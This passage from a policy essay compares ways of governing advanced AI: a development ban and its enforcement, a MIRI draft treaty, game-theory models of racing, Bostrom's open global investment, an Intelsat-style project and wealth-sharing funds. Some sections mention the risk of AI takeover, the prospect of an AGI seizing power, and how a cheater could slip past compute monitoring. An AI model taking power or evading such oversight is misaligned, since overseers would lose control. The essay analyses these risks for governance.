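What MIRI calls an "off switch" is the set of laws, institutions and technical means needed to stop AI development everywhere. Governments could create these before agreeing that a halt was necessary, and MIRI thinks they should start early because the work could take years. A disaster might then persuade them to halt briefly, giving them time to arrange a longer moratorium. But MIRI warns that there may be no disaster small enough to serve as a warning, so governments might have to act without one. Work on narrow AI systems, for example in medicine, could continue during a halt.

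The argument for a ban depends heavily on MIRI's view that extinction is the likely result. Hadshar and Davidson, who put the risk of an AI takeover below 10 per cent, give more weight to the concentration of power. But even a 5 per cent chance of extinction could justify preparing for a halt that governments might never impose, provided that the preparations were not themselves dangerous.

MIRI also published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the House bill, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. They would also restrict research into more efficient training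 methods, so that the threshold would lose its effectiveness more slowly.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. At the rate used in the table, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape registration could not quickly break the training limit alone. Ten such clusters could do it in about six months if their owners found a way to combine them efficiently.

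### How inspectors could check

Inspectors would have to track chips from the factory to the data centre and then check what they were being used for. Tracking them is easier now because very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. MIRI considers control of chips a very promising way to enforce a halt at present, but warns that it would work much less well if more suppliers appeared before the halt. China's effort to build its own chips could add such suppliers.

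Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. If the allegations are true, even a government that controls exports can lose track of where chips go.

A few missing chips could matter. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-class chips and inspectors lose track of 1 per cent of them, or 200,000. If all of these were in one place, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in a day and a half, but they would use as much electricity as a small city and would be hard to hide. A more cautious cheat could perform the same number of operations with 1,000 chips in about ten months, using too little electricity to attract much attention.

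Inspectors could check what known chips are doing by requiring data centres to keep records, then rerunning a sample of the recorded work to see whether the results match. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. The chips could still run models for customers but would be much less useful for training a large model. Both methods would require a rival state to let foreigners, or equipment that foreigners trust, into its most sensitive buildings.

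Countries may break a ban that relies on promises alone. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. A halt on AI would be easier to enforce in one respect, because chips can't be made in a small laboratory as pathogens can, but stolen models and better algorithms would be harder to control because they fit on a hard drive.

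### If other countries continue

A ban in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to overtake it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute think tank, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argues that stopping alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". He points out that soon after the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced plans to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence.

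Anthropic's Dario Amodei has a similar objection. He wants to slow frontier AI development but considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company stopped, others would build it almost as fast, and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue.

Casar answers that slowing down is not enough. According to Roll Call, he says companies should not set the pace by how much risk they are willing to take, because that "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good reason to prefer law to voluntary promises, but it doesn't address foreign developers. The bill relies on diplomacy and export controls to deal with them, and would make a worldwide ban on superintelligence the aim of American policy.

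MIRI thinks a halt in one country would be useful only in special circumstances. The United States might stop first if it were confident that no other country's AI was dangerous yet, and use its restraint to bargain for a global halt. The bargaining would have to succeed quickly, because a long enough halt would erase the American lead.

### When a halt would be in a state's interest

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to ask when two rival states would halt out of self-interest. In their model, each state either races or pauses. A race carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control of superintelligence, and a pause carries none. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* = 1. If control is lost, each state suffers a loss of *C*, which can be far greater than 1.

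A larger lead improves a state's chance of winning, and so does racing while its rival pauses. How much either helps depends on *σ*, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If *s* is the safety level in a race, here 0.85, the benefit of speed is *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state that expects its rival to pause will also pause when

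*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × *q* − 1.

It will pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × [exp(*B*) − 1] × *q* − 1.

The two conditions produce four possible "worlds". In Preemption both states race. In Trust each will pause if it expects the other to, so they may end up either racing or pausing together. In Subversion the leader pauses but the laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony both pause. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the formulas give these results:

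| Cost of losing control, *C* | Evenly matched states | Leader has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

For evenly matched states, Trust begins when *C* reaches about 1.6 and Safe Harmony when it reaches 8.9. A halt is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. At *W* = 0.7, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9, so a promise to share the benefits of AI could help make a moratorium stable. Uncertainty also helps, because a state gains less from racing when speed is less likely to decide the winner. If *σ* doubles to 0.2 and *W* returns to 1, each state pauses whatever the other does once *C* exceeds about 2.2.

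The model helps answer the claim that states will always race. But a "pause" in it means developing superintelligence with full precautions, so one of the states still wins, which would not happen under a real ban. Suppose a mutual ban is worth only 0.2 to each state, and a state that breaks it is certain to build superintelligence first. Breaking the ban is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so a state keeps to it only if *C* is above about 4.3, compared with 1.6 in the original model. The model therefore supports a temporary or conditional halt better than a permanent ban.

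Roussel and colleagues recognise other limits. The states in their model choose only once, know the cost of failure and act as single decision-makers, whereas real governments also have to win elections. More players would probably make a halt harder. The 15 per cent risk is a judgement based on surveys. In one of them, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

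The evidence given that leaders are becoming more worried is also weaker than the model. It consists mainly of expert statements, American polls and government actions from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. None of it shows how Chinese leaders judge the danger. A halt in the Trust world would need both governments to think that losing control would be very harmful, and each to believe that the other thought so too.

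### Overhang

A ban could make later progress more abrupt. If companies keep buying chips to run existing models and researchers keep finding better algorithms, unused hardware or knowledge accumulates. This "overhang" would allow a sudden jump in capability once the ban ends or someone breaks it.

Suppose that during a three-year ban the number of chips doubles each year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. When the ban ends, developers could train a model with the equivalent of 216 (8 × 27) times as much computation as before. Without the ban, they would have reached the same point gradually and could have learned what goes wrong from several generations of models.

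A government could let developers use the overhang in stages. If it let them triple their effective computation every six months, they would need about two and a half years to use it all. Testers would have time to study each generation of models, but this works only if the government chooses when the ban ends. If a rival breaks the ban first, developers will want to use everything they have at once.

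A strict ban would also build up less overhang. Investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could train better models on them, and restrictions on research would slow the improvement of algorithms. But some of the restricted research might make AI safer. Much safety work consists of retraining models and seeing what changes, and the House bill would forbid retraining advanced systems during the pause.

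### Governments that exempt themselves

A ban that bound companies but not the government would leave the state as the only lawful developer. The state could then gain the concentrated power of a national project without buying out or merging any companies. Officials could easily argue for such an exemption by saying they needed secret research to detect or defend against illegal AI.

The American sponsors' summary of 23 September applies the ban to every "person or entity" and mentions no exception for the military or intelligence agencies, but this wording may not cover them. American courts presume that "person" in a law excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the Supreme Court applied this rule to the Postal Service in 2019. "Entity" could have a wider meaning, but a sentence expressly binding federal agencies would be much safer.

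S. 2938, a bill in Congress, would require officials to develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization", according to Congress.wiki. Although the bill would only require a plan, a law meant to prevent superintelligence could in this way prepare the government to own it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed five states to keep their nuclear weapons while they negotiated disarmament, and all five still have them. A treaty on AI that let the United States and China continue "defensive" research could create a similar lasting divide between those two countries and the rest of the world.

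MIRI accepts that any safe route requires giving fewer parties control over AI. It thinks the danger of authoritarian rule is greatest if a halt comes after one country has gained a strategic advantage, and relatively low if many countries build the off switch for AI development together. This is a strong argument for halting early, but the most powerful members of an agreement could still change its rules or ignore them later.

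### The power to enforce

Whoever enforced a ban would have great power even without building AI. An American cabinet secretary could decide which companies may train a model, order a product disabled and seek to have a company dissolved. A president could use these powers to reward friends and punish critics. This worry has some basis, since one court found that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation.

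The scientists on the department's advisory board could warn against such abuse, but their role would only be advisory. Stronger safeguards would be quick appeals to a court, published reasons for every decision, and a rule applying the same limits to all developers. A simple compute threshold would help because it leaves officials less discretion than a judgement about "precursor characteristics" does.

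A ban would become harder to enforce as algorithms improved. In the earlier table, five years of improvement cut the time that 100 chips need to reach the same capability from almost eight years to 12 days. To prevent that, an agency would have to monitor university laboratories and small businesses as well as giant data centres. If the ban also restricted research, the agency would have to monitor what scientists wrote and shared. A ban that at first applied to a handful of companies could therefore come to require surveillance of a large part of computing, unless it gave researchers enough time to make AI safe first.

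### The benefits forgone

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom tries to calculate what people would lose by waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will eventually die without much better medicine. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. At a 20-year-old's death rate, they would live for about another 1,400 years on average. Building superintelligence would then raise life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone was above about 97 per cent.

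Some delay can still be worthwhile on these assumptions. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so if the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, and a ten-year halt if it lowers it by more than about 6 points. A permanent ban gives up the benefits of AGI altogether, so it makes sense only if the risk is above the 97 per cent limit. Bostrom finds that in many versions of his model the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

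Supporters of a ban expect to keep some of these benefits. Roll Call reports that Casar is excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs" and says the bill would not pause all AI systems. MIRI wants narrow AI for biology and medicine to continue. Nobody knows how much narrow systems could achieve without more general ones. If they could find most of the cures, the loss from a ban would be far smaller than Bostrom's figures suggest.

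Bostrom's calculation also counts only people alive now. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

If only one person in ten received the treatment, average life expectancy would fall from 1,400 years to 176, and the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 77 per cent. But the other nine would face the same risk of death and gain nothing. For them, a ban would be better than any development that carried a risk of catastrophe, unless they had a credible promise of a share of the benefits.

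## Ownership and governance designs meant to spread the benefits

A promise to share the benefits of AGI could take several forms. People around the world could own shares in the company that builds it, several governments could own the project together, or a developer could keep control but hand over part of its profits. A measure of how evenly each design would spread ownership helps in comparing them with a national project.

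### How unequal a national project would be

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. To calculate it, line people up from poorest to richest and plot the share of the total that the poorest 10 per cent own, then the poorest 20 per cent, and so on. Perfect equality produces a straight diagonal line, and inequality makes the curve sag below it. If *B* is the area under the curve, in a square with sides of 1, the coefficient is

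*G* = 1 − 2*B*.

Bostrom applies the Gini coefficient to a US national project that gives every American an equal stake and everyone else nothing. Americans are 4.2 per cent of humanity, so the Lorenz curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle 0.042 wide and 1 high, or 0.021. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice that area, or about 0.96. Bostrom puts the figure for worldwide stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, selling AGI shares on the world's stock markets would spread ownership slightly more evenly than the national project would.

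The stock market figure is Bostrom's own rough estimate. He starts from a coefficient of 0.889 for global wealth and raises it because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of listed shares but only about 35 per cent of all wealth.

A simple formula shows how sensitive the comparison is. If a fraction *p* of humanity owns everything, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is *g*, the global figure is

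*G* = 1 − *p*(1 − *g*).

If one person in five owns shares and the coefficient among shareholders is 0.8, the global coefficient is 0.96, the same as for the national project. Bostrom's ranking could therefore fail to hold if fewer people own shares than he assumes.

The national figure also understates inequality, because it assumes perfect equality among Americans. If the coefficient among Americans were 0.5, the global figure would rise to 0.98. If one American owned everything, it would rise to almost exactly 1. The global figure is therefore nearly the same whether 340 million people share a project equally or a dictator owns it, although the difference matters enormously for the concentration of power.

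Wide share ownership also doesn't give people equal control. Many people own shares through funds, whose managers usually vote on their behalf. Bostrom notes that three of these managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. He compares them to elected representatives, but savers don't elect fund managers and can only move their money elsewhere. People who vote their own shares have influence in proportion to their wealth, rather than one vote each as in a democracy.

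Bostrom argues that taxes would make the stock market model fairer than its coefficient suggests, because governments would spend part of the profits on people who own no shares. But he acknowledges that a company's taxes go mainly to the country where it is incorporated. If that country is the United States, much of the tax revenue would benefit the same 4.2 per cent of humanity.

### Open global investment

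Bostrom's preferred design is "open global investment", in which one or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them, and the host country's government would regulate the companies. He treats it as an ideal that real arrangements can approximate, and thinks the present system is already fairly close. It could therefore start without a treaty, which is its greatest practical advantage.

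In his most detailed example, a single American company sells three classes of shares. All three pay a part of the profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, while the other two classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. The company could also give some Class C shares to its founders or other important parties.

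These classes can separate income from control almost completely. If the company issued 900 Class A shares, 90 of Class B and 10 of Class C, the Class C owners would receive 1 per cent of the profits but cast 85 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. But founders have a strong reason to use such classes to keep control. Google's founders did so when they listed the company in 2004 and kept shares with ten votes each.

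Foreign governments, including China's, could buy shares up to a limit, perhaps 20 per cent of the company for any one country. Bostrom hopes that a rival state that owned shares would have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. He accepts that this would not persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects today. They would still fear depending on American technology, because Washington could forbid the company to export its best systems, and Chinese shareholders might then receive dividends from AI that could not be used in China.

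Foreigners will invest only if they trust the American government not to seize the company once it becomes valuable. Bostrom suggests that the government promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell, and write these promises into laws and treaties. The company could also place data centres and other assets abroad. Influential people in many countries would own shares, giving them a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

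Bostrom's boldest protection is a remote switch controlled by a group of countries. Each would hold a key and regularly send a signed message to the company's American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six would have to stay silent to shut the data centres down. This would give foreign investors real power over the host government, so it is hard to imagine an American president accepting it, especially if hospitals and the armed forces relied on those data centres.

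The host government would keep its power to regulate. It could forbid a product, stop the training of more advanced models until they met safety standards, and vet staff to prevent espionage. Bostrom sees this as a double veto, because both the company and the government would have to agree to a dangerous project, whereas a national project would need only the government's agreement.

Open investment would not end the race if there were several companies, because they would continue to compete. Bostrom takes no position on the number of companies. The government could create a single leader by subsidising one company, restricting its rivals' access to chips and waiving antitrust law so that it could buy those rivals. This would end the race within the United States, but it would also create the dominant company that critics of private control fear, even if more people owned shares in it.

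### Objections to open investment

The design would reward people who already own AI companies. Founders and early investors could become immensely rich if the public has to buy shares from them. Some critics think this is especially unfair because they believe these people made the world more dangerous by racing to build AGI. Bostrom replies that people invested their time and money under the existing rules, so there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He would allow higher taxes on extremely large gains, such as an extra 10 percentage points on gains above a trillion dollars, but thinks rates close to 100 per cent would destroy the design.

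This answers the charge that the model rules out redistribution, but not the complaint that late investors would pay a high price for a small part of the company. People who cannot afford shares would get nothing directly. Bostrom suggests that charities, religious organisations and governments could buy shares for those people and let them vote on how to use the influence, but the model doesn't require anyone to do this. He replies that the poor would probably have even less influence over an American national project or a closely held company. That is true, but giving the poor more influence than those alternatives would is a low standard.

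Another objection is that the model does little to stop a company from using its AGI to take power, or to stop the AGI from taking power itself. Bostrom answers that every design faces the danger of an AI takeover, and that a government laboratory could also abuse its AGI. In his model, the company could refuse to release a dangerous system, and the government could forbid its release.

But the model's protections weaken the government's veto. A law that prevents officials from seizing a well-run company also prevents them from seizing one that is planning a coup, and data centres abroad would be out of their reach either way. The government could still regulate, but Bostrom admits that ordinary regulation would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. He compares it to a military campaign, which commanders have to direct as it unfolds because no rule book could anticipate it. The government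 might therefore have to place officials inside the company or form a partnership with it. A closer partnership would make the two vetoes less independent and the arrangement more like state control.

### Sharing control as Intelsat did

The United States has shared control of a strategic technology before, despite having a large lead in it. In the early 1960s the telephone company AT&T planned a satellite network that would have served mainly rich countries. The American government wanted to win over poorer countries during the Cold War, so in 1964 it joined European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in founding Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran a global satellite system. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar examine Intelsat as a model for an AGI project in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), without claiming that such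 a project is desirable.

Members invested in the system and received a return on their money, access to the technology and votes in proportion to their use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock over budgets, contracts or launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, so the United States could proceed with the support of those three countries and without Europe's.

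Intelsat was founded only two years after an American law authorised it, and its satellites covered the world by 1969. Forethought attributes this speed partly to the small number of negotiating countries and partly to a decision to postpone the hardest questions. The founding agreement was temporary, and its replacement in 1973 limited the United States to 40 per cent of the votes.

Intelsat also spread access. Its rules barred price discrimination, so when competition forced it to charge less in rich countries, customers in poor countries paid less too. Rich countries then had less reason to support it, and its members privatised it in 2001. It had not been the only system for long. The Soviet Union launched a small rival in 1971, and regional networks followed.

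The comparison with AGI is weakest on the promise to share control later. American negotiators made that promise when everyone expected their technological lead to shrink. If AGI widened that lead, the United States would have less reason to give up votes when the temporary agreement expired. AGI might also help its largest owner break free of the other members, which a satellite network cannot do.

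### MacAskill's plan for an AGI project

MacAskill draws on this history to propose a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The suggested founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Democracies other than the United States would first form a coalition so that they could bargain with Washington as a group. They could offer money, talent and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chip-making equipment.

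Ownership would look like this:

| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other founding members together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally among countries and half by population |
| Other governments, companies and investors | 23%, sold in stages |

This can be compared with Bostrom's figures. The eight smaller founding members have about 5 per cent of the world's population. Suppose governments share their stakes equally among their citizens and the 10 per cent goes to people outside the founding countries. The global Gini coefficient would be about 0.60 if the shares sold to investors were spread evenly over the rest of humanity, and about 0.85 if a handful of rich investors bought them all. Both figures are lower, and so more equal, than those for a national project or the stock market, but they rely on the same generous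 assumption of equality within each country.

The gaps would still be large. An American would own about 12 times as much as if the whole project were divided equally among everyone on earth. The 5 per cent that the project distributes by population would give a person in a poor country about a twentieth of that equal share.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The membership requirement may turn out to be more important, because the United States could end up with two thirds of the votes by itself. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but could not vote. If they bought the full 23 per cent and the project counted only countries' votes,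 the American share of the vote would rise to 68 per cent.

The plan includes physical safeguards against the United States taking the project for itself. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member could shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them into parts, so that unlocking a model would require six founding members. These measures would make a seizure harder, but a model has to be unlocked while it is running, which may be almost all the time. During that time, the safeguards would depend on foreign governments noticing a seizure and shutting down the data centres before American officials disabled the shutdown switches.

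One of the plan's main aims is to end the race. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and contract one or more existing companies to build AGI for it. The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as would otherwise happen, to give it enough of a lead to stop when necessary. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over the final stages of its development.

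Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap but restricted access to the AI, a share of the 10 per cent and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training would lose all AI-related trade. The plan invites China to join, though not as a founder, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. China might reasonably see a project with an American majority as a threat and race harder, which would replace a race among companies with one between two blocs.

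Security is another difficulty. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a project involving many countries could hardly prevent the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make it undesirable. A small founding group reduces the problem but leaves more people unrepresented. MacAskill calls the restricted membership unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from making all the decisions. He tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, though he worries that it could be bureaucratic and could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

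### A CERN for AI

Another model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider. Its member states pay for it jointly and each has one vote on its council. An AGI project with the same rules would give the United States much less control than MacAskill's plan does and spread influence more widely among governments. But a country that paid most of the cost might not accept having the same vote as the smallest member.

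Bostrom thinks a CERN for AI could be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to other great powers, but he also sees serious practical problems. Governments would need to provide enormous sums and agree on a new organisation while companies kept developing AI rapidly. Staff from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, would have access to secrets that spies badly wanted. CERN has never had to solve this problem because its physicists publish their results.

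A joint international laboratory would not end the race. Companies and national projects could continue unless their governments banned them, and Bostrom doubts that any joint laboratory feasible today would be large enough to gain a commanding lead. He argues that if governments agreed to close their own projects, they might be equally willing to support a single company with worldwide investors. But he concedes that some states might trust an international laboratory more than an American company, even if they could buy shares in the company.

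Equal votes would formally prevent any one member from controlling the project, but they would be less useful if the laboratory's director and senior staff controlled an AGI that the council did not understand. The country hosting the data centres could also seize them. A CERN for AI would therefore need safeguards like the divided models and shutdown switches in MacAskill's plan.

### An international monopoly

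The most ambitious design would put all advanced AI under one international body. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) takes the idea from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The authority would have controlled the world's uranium and thorium, including the mines. The report argued that inspectors could not keep countries safe if rival states still ran their own nuclear programmes.

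A monopoly on AI would similarly control the supply of advanced chips. This could make inspections less intrusive. If a state has its own large data centres, inspectors need to know what every chip is doing, but if only the international body has enough chips to build AGI, they mainly need to find out whether anyone else has acquired some. Emery-Xu and colleagues also think the body might stay ahead because it had pooled too many resources for any rival to catch up.

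Better algorithms could undermine this control. In computer vision, the computation needed to train a model halves about every six months, according to research cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues. At that rate, a rogue project five years later would need only about a thousandth as many chips. The monopoly could stay ahead by improving its own systems, but a long lead would not protect people if even a modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

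If it worked, the monopoly would end the race more completely than the other designs, but it would create the greatest concentration of power. The body's staff could seize power, or one group of states could gain control and exclude the rest. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest requiring cryptographic keys from several countries for training runs, or placing data centres where any great power could attack them. They also note that the body might lack the military equipment to dominate the world, but this is little reassurance if its AGI could design weapons and direct their production, or persuade a state with an army to help.

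The original plan failed when the Soviet Union rejected the version the United States presented to the United Nations. An international AI monopoly would face the same distrust, and poorer countries would also have reason to fear a body controlled by rich ones. A monopoly might instead develop gradually if AI cost so much that only one developer could compete. Governments would then have to turn that monopoly into an international one after its owners had become powerful enough to resist.

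Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is too early to know which form of international governance would work best. They consider a non-proliferation agreement the most feasible, because it has a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation and lets the leading powers keep their advantage. The great powers would limit who could build advanced AI and offer everyone else some of its benefits. Under such an agreement, most countries could receive income and access but permanently have no say, and the members could still race one another.

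### Sharing income without sharing control

Governments might find it easier to share AGI's profits than to share control of it. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits if those profits reached a substantial fraction of world economic output. The expected cost to companies would be low because they would sign while such profits still seemed unlikely.

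Suppose a company promises to give away half of any annual profit above 1 per cent of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is $1.2 trillion, and a company that later earned $2.2 trillion in a year would owe $500 billion, or about $60 for each person on earth. The promise would be hard to enforce, because a company with that much money would have every reason to challenge the contract, and no court could compel it to pay if it had also gained a decisive strategic advantage.

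A company can later remove a cap on investors' returns, as OpenAI did. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit. When it restructured in 2025, it replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, which have no cap. The nonprofit received a large stake in return, so it kept some claim on the profits.

Recent American proposals would transfer shares now instead of relying on a promise about the future. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had spent more than a year discussing a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to the government, which would help finance a fund that let Americans benefit from AI companies' profits. OpenAI had separately proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in both frontier developers and companies that use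 AI, and could pay its returns to households. Investing in both would protect the fund if AI models became cheap and most of the profits went to the businesses using them.

Sam Altman's suggestion that leading AI companies each give up 5 per cent of their shares, which Moon reported in July 2026, is far smaller than Bernie Sanders's plan for 50 per cent public ownership. President Trump nevertheless said in June that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics. An example shows how much the percentage matters. Suppose the companies are worth $5 trillion in total, the fund pays out 4 per cent of its value each year, and 340 million Americans share the money equally:

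| Public stake | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250 billion | $29 |
| 50% | $2.5 trillion | $294 |

The companies would have to be worth $17 trillion for a 50 per cent stake to fund Sanders's $1,000 dividend at the same 4 per cent payout. They might well be worth more if AGI took over a large share of work, which is when people would need the money most. But if the profits went to chipmakers or to companies outside the fund, the dividend would be smaller than hoped.

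A 50 per cent stake, unlike a donated 5 per cent, could bring back the dangers of state control. Taking half of a company without paying for it would also break the promise not to expropriate investors, on which open global investment depends. Neither plan would give any income to people outside the United States, even though customers abroad contribute to the profits.

### When concentrated markets make sharing easier

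Governments can obtain part of AI's profits through taxes as well as public ownership. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (Nayebi, 2026) models how productive AI would have to be before either could pay for a large programme of transfers. Its example is a payment of $12,000 a year to every American adult, which would cost about 11 per cent of national output. Nayebi uses this payment as a benchmark and does not recommend it.

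The result depends heavily on what share of AI income the public receives. If the government collects 14.5 per cent, roughly the effective federal tax rate on American companies, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive at automatable tasks as earlier automation was. If the public share rises to 33 per cent, the requirement falls to 3.2 times. For a programme costing 5 per cent of national output, the requirement is 3.3 times at the lower public share and 1.9 times at the higher one.

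Moving from a 33 per cent public share of the profits to full public ownership would triple the government's share but only halve the required productivity, from 3.2 to about 1.6. In Nayebi's formula, the requirement is inversely proportional to the public share raised to the power of 0.66. Raising the share from 14.5 to 33 per cent lowers the requirement by more. Higher costs under nationalisation could also cancel the gain from full ownership. Nayebi assumes that running AI and complying with regulations uses up 60 per cent of the income. If nationalisation raised this to 87 per cent, the government would be no better off than with a third of the profits from companies whose costs stayed at 60 per cent.

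Nayebi also finds that a less competitive AI market makes the transfers easier to fund. A company with few rivals can charge more than its costs, so the government has more profit to tax. With the government collecting 14.5 per cent, his formula gives these results:

| Number of equally large AI companies | How productive AI must be, compared with earlier automation |
|---|---|
| One | 3.4 times |
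| Two | 4.6 times |
| Five | 5.2 times |
| Perfect competition | 5.6 times |

The figure for one company is a mathematical extreme, because under Nayebi's assumption about demand, all of a monopoly's output would become profit. The direction of the effect is more credible than that figure, and most of the effect disappears once there are a few competitors.

Monopoly can still leave people worse off. Suppose a company without competitors charges $50 a month for a service that would cost $30 in a competitive market. Each customer loses $20. If the government collects a third of the extra profit and returns it to the public, people get back less than $7 of each $20. Those who can't afford the higher price lose access to the service. Nayebi presents his result as one about funding, and his model does not include harm to customers, innovation, workers or democratic accountability.

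The finding is still a problem for anyone who hopes both to fight concentrated power and to use AI profits to pay for large transfers. Breaking up a dominant company would lower prices and the profits available to tax. Customers would get part of the benefit directly, but someone who has lost a job to AI may need an income more than a cheaper AI service. A government that makes the market more competitive may therefore have to collect a larger share of the remaining profit or find the money elsewhere.

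Nayebi also warns that the country where an AI company is headquartered may not be the only one with a fair claim to its profits, because workers, customers and suppliers in many countries contribute to them. Countries that mainly buy AI services from abroad may collect little tax, however productive the AI becomes, unless they can tax payments to foreign companies or agree on how to divide the revenue.

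### The arrangements and designs compared

The table assumes that each arrangement or design works as intended.

| Arrangement or design | Who receives the income | Who has access | Who has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private control | Shareholders, and governments through taxes | Customers who can pay, as long as the company wants to sell | Managers, directors and owners of voting shares, within the law |
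| State control | Citizens of one country, if the legislature distributes it | Whoever officials allow | Voters of one country, on decisions they know about |
| Uncoordinated development | Owners of several companies or states; customers gain from lower prices | Many customers and users of open-weight models | Many developers and governments, but few members of the public |
| Development ban | Nobody receives income from AGI | Nobody has AGI; people may keep weaker AI | Governments that can enforce or lift the ban |
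| Open global investment | Investors worldwide, and mainly the host country through taxes | Customers, within the host country's export rules | Owners of voting shares, and the host government |
| Intelsat for AGI | Mostly the United States, with smaller shares for other countries and investors | Members, with restricted access for other countries in good standing | The United States on most decisions; founding members jointly on major ones |
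| CERN for AI | Member states, if they agree to sell its services | Member states, and others if they choose | Member states, with equal votes if it copies CERN |
| International monopoly | Participating countries, under rules they would have to agree | Participating countries, under the body's rules | Whichever states or officials govern the body |
| Windfall Clause | People or causes named in the agreement | No change | No change |
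| 5% public wealth fund | Americans receive a small part of the profits | No change | Little or no change |
| 50% public ownership | Americans receive half of the profits | No change unless the government uses its votes | Whoever votes the public's shares, alongside the other owners |
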